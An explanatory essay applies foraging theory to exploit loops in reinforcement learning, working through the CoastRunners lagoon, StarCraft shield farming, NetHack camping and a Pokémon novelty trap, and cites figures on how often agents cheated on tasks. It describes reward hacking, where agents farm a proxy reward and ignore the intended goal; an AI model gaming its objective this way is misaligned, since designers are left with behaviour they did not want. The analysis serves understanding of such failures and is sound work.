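# When Should an Agent Leave a Reward Patch? Foraging Theory Applied to Looping Exploits

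## Exploit loops and reward patches

An exploit loop is a repeated cycle of actions that earns an artificial agent reward without bringing it closer to the goal its designer intended. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to score well in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared, instead of racing. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

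Animals face a comparable choice when they feed. A bird in a bush full of berries can eat for as long as it stays, but gets nothing while flying to another bush. Ecologists call such a bush a patch, and have studied, in theory and experiment, when animals should leave one and when they actually do. According to the marginal value theorem, the central result, a forager maximising its long-run rate of gain should leave when its current rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment. If an exploit loop is a kind of patch, the same reasoning might let a designer calculate whether an agent gains by leaving, and might help explain why it stays. However, trained agents differ a good deal from birds in details that determine how much of the reasoning carries over.

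### Where the loops come from

CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The assumption proved wrong because of how the targets were laid out. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to the targets reappearing after they are hit. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems a sensible way to encourage following it, but if the items reappear, the player can earn just as much by staying near a few of them. They doubt that the boat would have circled forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. On this view,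 reading the reward rule alone is not enough to spot an exploit loop, because the loop also requires a place in the environment where the same reward keeps coming back.

Agents have also exploited games other than CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports many games in which the agent farmed points and ignored the mission, found while building a platform that gives researchers access to more than 1,000 older console and arcade games. It calls this behaviour reward farming and defines reward as the increase in game score. Its two examples are clips from Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, in which the characters move in endless loops because points accrue quickly there. The clips don't include scores, so they show that the behaviour exists but little about how well it scored.

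Dharna and colleagues describe other kinds of loops. In combat exercises based on the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regenerate. The agents learned to delay the kill, let the shields recover and then strike again. In a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going deeper. An agent playing Pokémon Red, rewarded for every screen that looked new, settled in the starting town beside animated water and flowers.

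Researchers call all of these reward hacking, which Dharna and colleagues define as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. It remains common in current systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. For four models with reports from November 2026, agents cheated in between 0.8 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and 18.6 percent (Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen) of runs.

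### The terms of reinforcement learning

All the game-playing agents above learned by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, a policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete run, such as a race that ends at the finish line or a time limit.

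The aim of training is a policy with a high return, meaning the total reward from a given moment onwards. Most researchers discount that total. They pick a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward's weight by γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that stays still and so never reaches the object that would have rewarded it. With γ at 1, every future reward counts in full, and an endless stream of reward adds up to infinity. For values in between, a reward R received at every step forever has the finite value R/(1 − γ). A loop that yields one point per step is worth 100 points at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

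The value of a distant reward is much more sensitive to γ than that of a steady one. A reward of 100 points that lies 100 steps away is worth about 37 points at γ = 0.99, but less than a hundredth of a point at γ = 0.9. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes 0.99 as the usual setting but uses 0.9 for its own experiment, on a small gridworld called the Boat Race.

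The reward in training is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some current examples, including user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. In CoastRunners the proxy was the game score, but the designers wanted a boat that finished quickly and ahead of the others. Rewarding the goal itself sometimes works, but often it does not, as in NetHack. The goal there is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Dharna and colleagues explain that agents do this so rarely that a reward for it alone would give them nothing to learn from. Agents therefore also get points for killing monsters and collecting gold, and the camping agents farmed these points.

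Exploration means trying actions other than those that currently look best, in case one turns out to be better. Textbooks contrast it with exploitation, which means using what the agent has already learned. Exploitation in this sense is an ordinary part of learning and is unrelated to exploits or loopholes.

### What is missing from the CoastRunners case

OpenAI did not publish the discount factor or the value of finishing the race for the agent. The post also omits the episode length and the learning algorithm. Without these details, nobody can calculate exactly whether the boat would have gained by leaving the lagoon.

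The post contains one relevant comparison: according to OpenAI, the circling boat scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally. This is stronger evidence than the 20 percent margin over human players, who were presumably trying to win and may have passed up points to do so. But it doesn't fully answer the question, for two reasons. First, final scores ignore timing, while an agent that maximises discounted return values early points more than late ones. Second, a boat could also circle for most of the episode and then head for the finish, which might score more than either circling throughout or completing the course normally if finishing earned a bonus worth the trip.

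### The lagoon as a patch

In foraging terms, the lagoon is a patch and the finish line is a distant source of reward. While the boat travels between them, it misses the points it could have earned by staying. The patch refills when the targets reappear. A forager would judge the lagoon against the background rate, which is the average reward per step over the whole game, including travel.

The patch model fits CoastRunners imperfectly. A patch in the strict sense is surrounded by unrewarded travel, but the CoastRunners course has targets along it, so a boat that left the lagoon would earn some reward on the way. The finish line also differs from a new berry bush, where a bird can go on feeding, because crossing the line ends the race and all further reward. A goal that gives its reward once and ends the episode is a terminal goal. If the boat could start a new lap and earn reward again,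 the finish line would be a repeatable goal, which is closer to what ecologists usually study.

Depletion matters even more. A feeding bird eats the easy berries first and then finds the rest more slowly, until leaving becomes worthwhile. The boat times its circle so that the targets are always back when it arrives, so its rate of gain need never fall. The StarCraft agents controlled the refill themselves by sparing enemies instead of killing them, because a spared enemy grows a new shield that can be damaged again. The Pokémon patch should have run out, because its designer, Whidden, stored each rewarded screen in an index and gave no reward for a screen that closely matched a stored one. But the water, flowers and passing characters moved in so many combinations that new screens kept appearing. When Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the town stopped yielding reward and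 the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

### Two meanings of leaving

"Leaving" a loop can mean that a trained policy stops looping during an episode, or that training replaces the looping policy over many updates. People who discuss exploit loops easily confuse the two, and the difference affects what foraging theory can contribute.

The policy is fixed during an episode, so the boat can leave the loop only if the policy already allows it. If the policy is deterministic and each circle brings the boat back to exactly the same observed state, with the same targets standing, the boat will repeat the circle until the episode ends. For it to leave after, say, ten circles, something in its observations has to change from one circle to the next, such as a clock or the number of targets left. For an animal, the dwindling food provides that change. A stochastic policy might take the boat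 out of the loop by chance, but it could just as well bring it back.

Training adjusts the agent's policy over many episodes so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. In Rogero's account, simple learning systems found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it. The agent would learn to leave the lagoon only if training included episodes in which the boat left, reached a better source and earned more as a result. Briefly steering out of the circle doesn't help, because the boat loses points immediately and gains only if it keeps going. Random deviations are less likely to carry the boat across a longer unrewarded stretch.

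Either kind of leaving can happen without the other. A policy that circles ten times and then races to the finish leaves the patch in every episode, even if training settled on that policy long ago and has hardly changed it since. A policy that ignores the lagoon from the start never leaves it, because training has already dropped the loop. Foraging theory applies directly only to departure within an episode. The marginal value theorem compares the rate of gain in a patch with the rate elsewhere and takes both as given. It does not explain how a learner comes to know the rate elsewhere, which is often the harder problem in reinforcement learning. The distinction is less sharp in animals, since a bird learns about its surroundings in the same life in which it feeds.

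### Best-paid behaviour or a missed alternative

A designer with a looping agent needs to know whether the loop earns the most reward available or the learner has missed something better. In a reward-optimal loop, the agent earns at least as much proxy reward, discounted as in its own objective, as it would by going to the goal. More exploration will not fix this, and a more capable learner would probably find the loop sooner. In a discovery failure, going to the goal would earn more, but training did not sample it often enough for the agent to learn that. The reward may then be adequate, and a designer who rewrites it could be fixing the wrong thing.

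Published accounts rarely settle which of these applies. Google DeepMind (2020) states that the reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners changed the optimal policy to going in circles. That is quite plausible, and the score comparison in the original post supports it, but the claim goes beyond what OpenAI documented, because an optimal policy must beat every alternative, including the mixed plan. The StarCraft loop looks like a better candidate for reward-optimality. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers who ran those experiments, told Dharna and colleagues that the cycle of recovery and attack maximised reward under the existing system, which seems plausible.

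The looping agents in Gym Retro may have been earning as many points as they could or missing a larger reward elsewhere. OpenAI attributed the loops to how quickly they earned points, which suggests that looping did earn more. But OpenAI also wrote in the same post that the learning algorithms of 2018 struggled with games that have sparse rewards or require planning more than a few seconds ahead. If an agent acts fifteen times a second, a prize half a minute away is 450 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.99 could by itself make that prize worth almost nothing to the agent. An agent that kept looping for that reason would be in a reward-optimal loop, even though a human looking at the final score might conclude that it had missed the prize.

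NetHack and Pokémon are mixed cases too. The camping NetHack agents had practically no chance of reaching the amulet, so they could hardly have learned to value it. But their reward was the game score, and they might have scored higher on deeper levels. Whidden explained the Pokémon agent's behavior by saying that novelty rewards were much easier to farm in the starting town than on the road to the next one. That could mean the starting town gave a higher return, or only that the agent found its rewards first during training. Telling which is true would require comparing the return from watching the flowers with the return from a run that goes on to the next town, both at the discount factor the agent trained with.

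## The marginal value theorem and what it assumes

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which gives a condition that the best time to leave a patch must meet. A forager that leaves each patch very early spends most of its time travelling, while one that leaves very late spends time searching a nearly empty patch when there are full ones elsewhere.

### Deriving the leaving condition

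Suppose for now that all patches are alike. Let g(t) be the total reward a forager has collected from a patch after t steps there. Ecologists call this the gain curve. It starts at zero, rises steeply at first and flattens as the patch is depleted. Its slope, g′(t), is the current rate of gain. Travel to the next patch takes τ steps.

A full cycle consists of τ steps of travel and t steps of feeding, and it yields g(t). Because the forager repeats this cycle over and over, its long-run rate equals the yield of one cycle divided by the cycle's length:

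R(t) = g(t)/(t + τ)

The forager controls only t. To find the best value, differentiate:

R′(t) = [g′(t)(t + τ) − g(t)]/(t + τ)²

At the maximum this derivative is zero, which means that its numerator is zero, so the best stay t* satisfies

g′(t*) = g(t*)/(t* + τ)

The left side is the current rate of gain at the moment of leaving. The right side is the background rate, which is the long-run rate of gain over the whole cycle, including travel. As with any average, one more step in the patch raises the long-run rate if the current rate is above it and lowers it if the current rate is below it.

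*MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026), an interactive demonstration of the theorem, describes the background rate as an opportunity cost of time, meaning that a step spent in the patch has to earn at least as much as an average step in the whole habitat. Pavlic also compares this cost to a discount rate, but the two are only loosely similar. The opportunity cost subtracts the same amount for each step, however far off a reward is, so an agent that discounts will generally leave at a different time.

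We can also find t* by plotting the gain curve against time and drawing a straight line to it from the point on the time axis τ steps left of the origin. The line rises by g(t) over a horizontal distance of t + τ, so its slope is the long-run rate for a stay of t steps. The steepest such line is tangent to the curve and touches it at t*. If the next patch is further away, the starting point moves left, the tangent becomes less steep, and t* increases.

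### A worked example

Take a patch that pays 1/30 of a point per step at first, with the rate falling by about 1 percent at every step:

g′(t) = (1/30)e^(−0.01t)

Adding this up over a visit gives g(t) = (10/3)(1 − e^(−0.01t)), so the patch holds about 3.33 points in all. Write λ for the decay rate, 0.01, and put both expressions into the leaving condition. The 1/30 cancels, which leaves

e^(λt) − 1 − λt = λτ

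The equation can't be solved for t algebraically, but trial and error on a calculator finds t quickly. For a travel time of 50 steps, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the best stay is about 86 steps. By then the current rate has fallen to 0.0141 points per step. The forager has collected 1.92 points in a cycle of 136 steps, an average that is also 0.0141 points per step, as the theorem requires. With 100 steps of travel, the best stay is about 115 steps.

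| Travel time (steps) | Best stay (steps) | Share of the patch taken | Long-run rate (points per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 34% | 0.0220 |
| 50 | 86 | 58% | 0.0141 |
| 100 | 115 | 68% | 0.0106 |
| 500 | 209 | 88% | 0.0041 |

Longer travel lowers the highest average rate the forager can achieve across the habitat, so it should stay in each patch until the rate there falls to that lower level, which takes longer. However, the best stay grows more slowly than the travel time. When travel takes 50 steps, one extra step of travel lengthens the best stay by about 0.74 of a step; at 100 steps, the increase is only 0.47.

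R(t) is quite flat near its peak. With 50 steps of travel, a forager that stays 115 steps instead of the optimal 86 loses a little over 2 percent of its long-run rate. Halving the optimal stay lowers the rate by about 11 percent, and doubling it lowers the rate by about 13 percent. An agent in training would thus get only a weak signal to correct a moderate error in its leaving time, and an agent whose stay differs moderately from the prediction may still get nearly as much reward as it could.

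Because the 1/30 cancels, doubling the reward in every patch would leave the best stay at 86 steps. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, prove that this holds for any gain curve if all patches are alike and the travel time stays the same. They also prove that the best stay lengthens with travel time even when a longer trip burns more energy. The ruler method leaves out this energy use, which changes the net gain curve, and assumes that a longer trip only adds time.

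Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, notes that for some degenerate gain curves the best length of stay doesn't depend on travel time. A patch that yields reward at a constant rate and then abruptly runs out would behave this way, because the forager should leave when it runs out, however long the trip. Still, the effect of travel time is about the most robust prediction the theory has. Stephens credits the biologist John McNamara with a persuasive argument that any rate-maximising model would predict it, whatever the details of the leaving behaviour.

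### Several kinds of patch

When patches differ in richness, there is still a single background rate, and the forager should leave each patch when its rate of gain there drops to that level. It should skip any patch that yields less than the background rate even at the start. As Calcagno and colleagues point out, the ruler method alone no longer gives the answer, because the background rate now depends on the stays in all the patch types at once. If the background rate is already known, the method can still be used by finding where a line of that slope touches each gain curve.

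Suppose half the patches are those of the worked example and the other half yield half as many points at every step, with 50 steps of travel before each patch. The highest achievable background rate is then about 0.0111 points per step, and the forager should spend 110 steps in a rich patch and 41 in a poor one. If all the patches were poor, it should spend 86 steps in each, about twice as long, because there would be nothing better elsewhere. In the mixed habitat, the forager should skip the poor patches if they start below 0.0106 points per step, a little under a third of the rich patches' starting rate.

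The average stay in this mixed habitat is about 75 steps, compared with 86 in a uniform one. Calcagno and colleagues show that mixing always shortens the average stay for gain curves of this form. They also prove that improving one type of patch shortens the best stay in all the other types the forager uses. A designer therefore can't determine how long an agent ought to stay in a patch from the reward in that patch alone.

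### What happens without the assumptions

The theorem requires the rate of gain in a patch to fall eventually. Suppose instead that a patch yields a constant rate r for as long as the forager stays. The long-run rate is then rt/(t + τ), which rises towards r but never reaches it. The current rate always exceeds the average, so the leaving condition never holds and the forager should never leave. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020) shows that if patches yield different constant rates, the best policy is to find the richest patch and stay there. The CoastRunners lagoon is closer to a constant-rate patch than to a depleting one.

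Refill can have the same effect in a patch that does deplete. The theorem assumes that the forager can only use up the patch, but a reward that returns can keep the current rate from falling below some floor. Suppose the patch in the worked example never fell below 0.015 points per step. With 50 steps of travel, the most a forager could earn by moving on is 0.0141 points per step, so it should stay forever. With a floor of 0.010, it should leave after 86 steps, as before. In this simple case, refill either leaves the departure time unchanged or removes the reason to leave.

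Dividing by t + τ makes sense only if the forager can repeat the cycle indefinitely. When too few steps remain in an episode to reach another patch, leaving gains nothing, so the forager should stay no matter how little reward it is getting. A goal that ends the episode also breaks the assumption, so a designer has to compare the total reward from going to the goal with the total from staying.

The theorem also assumes that the supply of patches never runs out. Kilpatrick and colleagues consider a forager that can return to patches it has partly depleted. It empties the environment fastest if it tries to finish each patch before leaving, which means staying much longer than Charnov's condition would suggest.

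Charnov's model also assumes that the forager knows the gain curves and the travel time from the outset. A forager without that knowledge has to estimate the rate in the patch, the background rate or both. Kilpatrick and colleagues find that when the richness of a patch is very uncertain, even an ideal forager tends to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early.

The theorem also assumes that the forager maximises its long-run rate of gain. Stephens gives the example of an animal that every two minutes can choose between 1 joule of food after 30 seconds and 10 joules after a minute. The next offer comes at the same time either way, so the larger portion gives ten times the long-run rate. Yet animals in experiments of this kind sometimes take the smaller, quicker one. They also respond to variability, which makes no difference to a pure rate maximiser. Yellow-eyed juncos with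 enough food preferred a certain portion to a variable one with the same average, and juncos running an energy deficit preferred the variable one. Green (2004) notes in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy* that a forager reluctant to travel because of predators will stay longer in each patch. If a reinforcement-learning agent discounts future reward, its objective isn't the long-run rate either.

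*A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem* (Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil) notes that the theorem does not explicitly model where resources lie in space. This limits its use for a game like CoastRunners, where the reward on the way out of the lagoon may depend on the route.

### Oaten's objection

In Charnov's model, every visit of the same length to the same kind of patch yields the same reward. Real prey turn up one at a time and partly by chance. Charnov thought the theorem would extend easily to such cases. Allan Oaten disagreed, and in 1977 he published a model that included chance. According to Green's *Bayesian birds*, Oaten argued that stochastic models may produce qualitatively different results from deterministic ones.

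The patches in Oaten's model look alike but contain different numbers of prey. The forager knows how common each number is and how long travel takes, but it must search a patch to learn what it contains. Searching therefore provides information as well as food, and it may be worth staying a little longer in a patch with a low current capture rate because the next find could show that the patch is rich.

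Green works this out for an experiment that Lima published in 1984. Downy woodpeckers searched wooden dowels, each with 24 holes. Sixty percent of the dowels were empty, and each of the others had a piece of sunflower seed in exactly 12 holes. Green assumes that moving to another dowel takes as long as searching four holes. The best possible long-run rate is then 0.303 seeds in the time it takes to search one hole.

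Suppose that a bird left whenever its current rate was below the background rate of 0.303. On arrival, the chance of a seed in the next hole is 40 percent times one half, or 0.2, so the bird would leave at once. The same would happen at every dowel, and the bird would never eat.

McNamara's 1982 correction is that a forager should stay if some plan for the rest of the visit has an expected gain, divided by its expected time, that exceeds the background rate. Suppose a woodpecker has found two empty holes in a dowel. The chance of a seed in the third is only 7.5 percent, but a seed there would prove that the dowel is a full one, with 11 more seeds in the remaining 21 holes. If the bird plans to search the third hole and finish the dowel only if it finds a seed, it can expect 0.9 seeds in about 2.6 units of time, a rate of 0.35, so it should continue. After three empty holes, the same plan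 yields a rate of only 0.26, so the bird should leave.

The background rate in this comparison is unknown at the start because it depends on the leaving rule. Green guesses a rate, then works backwards from the last hole in the dowel, deciding at each point whether going on would beat the guess. The calculation also gives the resulting rule's long-run rate, which matches the guess when the guess is right.

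The optimal rule for the woodpeckers is complicated. A bird should also leave a dowel if it has found nine seeds in the first nine or ten holes, for example, since few can remain. But a bird that leaves when the first three holes are empty, and otherwise searches to the end, achieves almost 98 percent of the best rate. A bird that searches every dowel to the end finds 0.171 seeds per unit of time, little more than half the best rate. Lima's birds were inconsistent, sometimes leaving after one empty hole and sometimes after two or more, but Green calculates that they still achieved over 94 percent of the best rate. Green concludes that foraging behaviour should be judged by the rate it achieves and not by how closely it resembles the optimal rule, which is a sensible standard for trained agents too.

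Oaten's objection limits Charnov's theorem without overturning it. If the gain curve is fixed and always bends downwards, no later part of the visit can yield a higher rate than the present step, and McNamara's test gives the same answer as Charnov's. The tests give different answers when the current rate might rise, and Green lists several published papers that mistakenly use the current rate in this case. Stephens and Charnov pointed out in 1982 that Oaten's model covers only patches that a forager cannot tell apart on arrival.

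Stephens uses this work to identify two economic reasons for leaving a patch. The patch may be getting worse, as in Charnov's model, or experience may have shown that it is poor, as in Oaten's. An agent in an exploit loop that refills fully may have neither reason to leave.

### Rules a forager could follow

Charnov's equation is a condition that the best stay satisfies, and Stephens warns against reading it as a procedure. An animal, or a trained policy, needs some rule that it can carry out with what it observes. Stephens describes four:

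- a fixed-number rule: leave after finding a set number of prey;
- a fixed-time rule: leave after a set time in the patch;
- a giving-up-time rule: leave when a set time has passed since the last find;
- a rate rule: leave when the current rate drops to a critical level.

The best of these rules depends on how prey are spread over the patches. If every patch starts with the same number, each find means that one fewer remains, and a fixed-number rule makes sense. If the numbers vary widely, a find suggests that the patch is rich, so the forager should stay longer, as it does under a giving-up-time rule. In the intermediate case, prey are scattered at random and their numbers follow a Poisson distribution. Finds then carry no information about how many prey are left, and a fixed-time rule works well.

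Animals may combine rules. Stephens describes an experiment by Kamil, Yoerg and Clements in which blue jays fed from a patch that always ran out after the same number of prey. Counting would have been the ideal rule, but the jays seemed to mix counting with giving up after a run of bad luck. The experimenters argued that the mixture was safer, because a jay that only counted would miss the extra food if the patch became richer.

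*Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (Davidson and El Hady, 2018) combines several of these rules in one model. It borrows from neuroscience the idea of a decision as a quantity that drifts up or down with incoming evidence until it reaches a threshold. The forager enters a patch with this quantity, x, at zero. At each moment x changes by α − r(t), plus random noise, where r(t) is the food coming in and α is a constant drift. The forager leaves when x reaches the threshold. A slower running average tracks the background rate and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

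When α is positive and the threshold is above zero, time moves x towards the threshold and food moves it back. Davidson and El Hady call the version where α equals the starting rate of an average patch the density-adaptive strategy. When α is zero and the threshold is below zero, only food moves x, so the forager leaves after collecting a fixed amount. If food arrives continuously, there is no noise and the running average is correct, the forager stays exactly as long as Charnov's condition specifies under both settings.

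The rules give different results when a patch isn't what the forager expected. The table compares them, along with a fixed-time rule, in the worked example with 50 steps of travel. The forager has set its rule for the usual patch but meets one that yields 30 percent less or more throughout. The comparison assumes that such patches are too rare to affect the background rate.

| Leaving rule | Stay in a poorer patch | Stay in a usual patch | Stay in a richer patch |
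|---|---|---|---|
| Charnov's condition, richness known | 50 | 86 | 112 |
| Density-adaptive | 60 | 86 | 118 |
| Fixed time | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Fixed amount | 173 | 86 | 59 |

The density-adaptive forager comes close to the ideal without knowing in advance how rich the patch is. The fixed-amount forager leaves rich patches too early and poor ones too late. In a patch with half the usual reward, it would never leave, because it would wait for 1.92 points when the patch holds only 1.67. To prevent this, Davidson and El Hady also define a robust counting strategy, in which x drifts slowly towards the threshold even when the forager finds no food.

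In simulations of patches that varied in richness, the density-adaptive strategy earned close to the best possible rate, and robust counting earned less. The ranking reversed when all patches were equally rich and food came in a few large pieces, about four per optimal visit. In that case, robust counting beat the maximum rate given by the marginal value theorem. The theorem assumes that food arrives continuously, so it doesn't account for when a forager leaves relative to its individual finds, and a counting forager tends to leave just after one.

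The rules also require different information. An agent needs a clock to follow a fixed-time rule, a counter to follow a fixed-number rule, and some record of when the last reward came to follow a giving-up-time rule.

Davidson and El Hady give their forager the average richness and size of patches in advance. They suggest that it could instead use reinforcement learning, either to estimate those averages or to adjust the drift and the threshold directly in response to reward, but they simulate neither.

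## How animals and people leave patches

In experiments over nearly fifty years, birds, rodents, monkeys and people have usually stayed longer in a patch when travel between patches took longer, and longer in rich patches than in poor ones, as Charnov's theorem predicts. But most of them also stay longer than the theorem prescribes, and researchers disagree about why. The animal evidence is more relevant to a looping agent if the cause is one that agents share. Most agents discount future reward, and some animals seem to as well, but game-playing agents don't get full or have to watch for predators.

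### Tests of the theorem

In 1977 Richard Cowie published a test with great tits in an aviary. The birds searched artificial trees for pieces of mealworm buried in small pots of sawdust. Cowie varied the travel time by putting lids on the pots, since a lid that was harder to remove delayed the bird's next meal just as a longer flight would have. According to *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* (2025), which reviews the classic tests, the average stay rose with the average travel time along the curve that the theorem predicts. The birds stayed somewhat longer than a calculation based on time alone prescribed, but the fit improved when Cowie included the energy they spent travelling and searching.

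Wild patches rarely have clear edges, so it is hard to say when a forager has left one. In 2019, Pacheco-Cobos and colleagues inferred this from the movements of Nahua mushroom gatherers in Mexico. They tracked the gatherers by GPS and recorded the location of each find. After a find, gatherers took short steps and turned often. If they found nothing more, they switched to longer, straighter walks. The researchers treated this switch as leaving a patch and estimated how long after the last find it happened. Their estimate matched the optimum they had calculated from the theorem. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, list the gatherers with birds, fish, bees and rodents as foragers that behave as the theorem predicts, but also note many examples of overstaying. The mushroom study is weaker evidence than Cowie's in one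 respect, because nobody varied the travel time to see whether the gatherers would adjust.

Laboratory experiments on rats allow much tighter control. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) trained eight rats to press a lever for sugar water. The first press in a patch yielded 60, 90 or 120 microlitres, and each later press yielded 8 microlitres less than the one before. To leave a patch, a rat poked its nose into a port at the back of the chamber. The lever then withdrew, and after a delay of 10 or 30 seconds that stood in for travel, a lever on the other side offered a full patch.

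The rats took more harvests from the richer patches, and about 1.9 more from each patch when travel took 30 seconds. Both effects match the theorem. But the rats also took about 3.4 more harvests than was optimal, and this excess was about the same for both travel times.

### How common overstaying is

Peter Nonacs reviewed the published tests in 2001 and compared how long foragers stayed in patches with how long the theorem predicted they would stay. According to Carmel and Ben-Haim's *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* (2005), more than three quarters of those studies contradicted the prediction. Carmel and Ben-Haim themselves found 26 field and laboratory studies that allowed a direct comparison, including 24 that Nonacs had used. Foragers stayed significantly longer than predicted in 19 studies and about as long as predicted in four. In the other three, they left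 too early, or left rich patches too early and poor ones too late.

Later experiments mostly agree, with some exceptions. In *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023), both males and females stayed too long. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), the best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and the rats overstayed in every condition. However, the large sample of rats in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* stayed too long when travel was short and left too early when it was long. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* compares 52 people with 18 gerbils. Only the people overstayed, even though the experimenters had warned them that trying to find every reward would hurt their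 score.

Staying slightly too long in a patch barely lowers the reward rate, as in the worked example, but the rats stayed much longer than that. In one of Kane and colleagues' conditions, patches started at 90 microlitres, and each harvest and each trip between patches took 10 seconds. Four harvests per patch give the highest rate, 6.24 microlitres per second. Taking five lowers the rate by only about 1 percent, but taking eight, roughly what the rats did, lowers it by about 12 percent.

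### Learning the background rate

The theorem takes the background rate as known, but a forager has to learn it. Constantino and Daw studied how people do this in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015). Participants repeatedly chose between harvesting a resource that ran down and switching to a fresh one. *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards* describes a later study that used the task as an apple-picking game. Moving to a new tree took 6 or 12 seconds, trees lost apples quickly or slowly, and the conditions stayed the same for six and a half minutes at a time.

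Constantino and Daw compared two accounts of how people learn when to leave. In one, people keep a running average of reward per unit of time, including travel time, and leave when the next harvest looks worse than that average. In the other, they use temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the estimated value of each choice whenever a later estimate differs from it. The running average explained people's individual choices better. People can thus follow the theorem fairly closely without complicated calculations.

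A running average lags behind when conditions change. If ρ is the current estimate and r the latest reward, a simple learner replaces ρ with ρ + α(r − ρ), where α is a small learning rate. At α = 0.02, it takes about 34 steps to correct half of an error. A forager that moves from a poor region to a rich one will therefore expect too little elsewhere and stay too long. The opposite move makes it expect too much and leave too early, so slow learning alone doesn't explain why stays are usually too long.

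Foragers could stay longer in a patch if they learned faster from bad news than from good news. Garrett and Daw (2020), in *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, found roughly the opposite in people deciding which options to accept and which to pass up. Their participants adjusted more when the environment improved than when it got worse. This bias will tend to make people overestimate what is available elsewhere, which should shorten their stays.

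Practice should reduce errors that come from ignorance, but the evidence is mixed. In *BitterBuster*, a virtual-world experiment published in October 2026, people lost reward both by leaving patches too early and by staying too long. Their average effective reward rate rose from 0.078 in the first round to 0.117 in the third. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, the rats' first visits in a session were close to the optimal length or shorter, but later visits grew until some were nearly twice the optimum. If the rats had only been learning the background rate, their visits should have stopped lengthening near the optimum. Perhaps they became less hungry during the session and no longer fit the theorem's assumption of a pure rate maximiser.

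### Discounting

Kane and colleagues designed several experiments to distinguish between explanations of overstaying, some of which concern how a forager values rewards. A forager may dislike giving up a reward that is available now, which lowers the value of leaving by a fixed amount. The value it places on a reward may also grow more slowly than the reward's size, an explanation that Kane and colleagues trace to Constantino and Daw. The big first harvests of a fresh patch then count for less than they should, so the small harvests left in the current patch look better by comparison. A forager may also misjudge how long delays last, or discount later rewards.

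In one experiment, Kane and colleagues doubled every reward and every delay, which kept the reward per second the same, so the theorem predicts no change. In another, each harvest took 15 seconds in total, but in one condition 3 of those seconds came before the sugar water instead of after it. The theorem again predicts no change. A third experiment, with a new group of eight rats, lengthened the wait after each reward from 3 to 12 seconds. A rat should then leave earlier, because harvesting has become slower relative to travel, but the number of extra harvests it makes beyond the optimum may or may not change.

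| Explanation | Rewards and delays doubled | 3 seconds of waiting moved before the reward | Longer wait after the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of leaving | No change in overstaying | No change | No change |
| Large rewards undervalued | More | No change | No change |
| Delays misjudged | More | Less | More |
| Discounting | More | Less | More |
| Observed in rats | More, by 1.9 harvests | Less, by 2.3 harvests | No clear change |

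The second experiment is the most informative because neither a fixed penalty for leaving nor a lower valuation of large rewards can explain why 3 seconds of waiting mattered so much when the total time was the same. The rats cared about when the reward arrived within the harvest, as discounting predicts.

The third experiment is harder to interpret. Kane and colleagues argue that if rats overstayed because they underestimated the wait after a reward, they should have overstayed more when that wait was longer. The rats didn't, so the researchers conclude that misjudged delays are not the cause. But they also say that discounting predicts more overstaying in that condition. With only eight rats, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence against either explanation. The stronger argument for discounting comes from the statistical models they fitted to all five experiments.

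The best of these models combined a fast and a slow discount rate:

value = [ωe^(−βt) + (1 − ω)e^(−δt)] × reward

Here t is the delay, β and δ are the two discount rates, and ω sets the weight of each exponential. Most artificial agents have a single discount factor, which corresponds to keeping only one of the exponentials. With both, value drops steeply over the first few seconds and more gently afterwards, a pattern Kane and colleagues call quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It fitted the rats' behaviour better than a single exponential did, so an agent that discounts by a constant γ resembles the rats only roughly.

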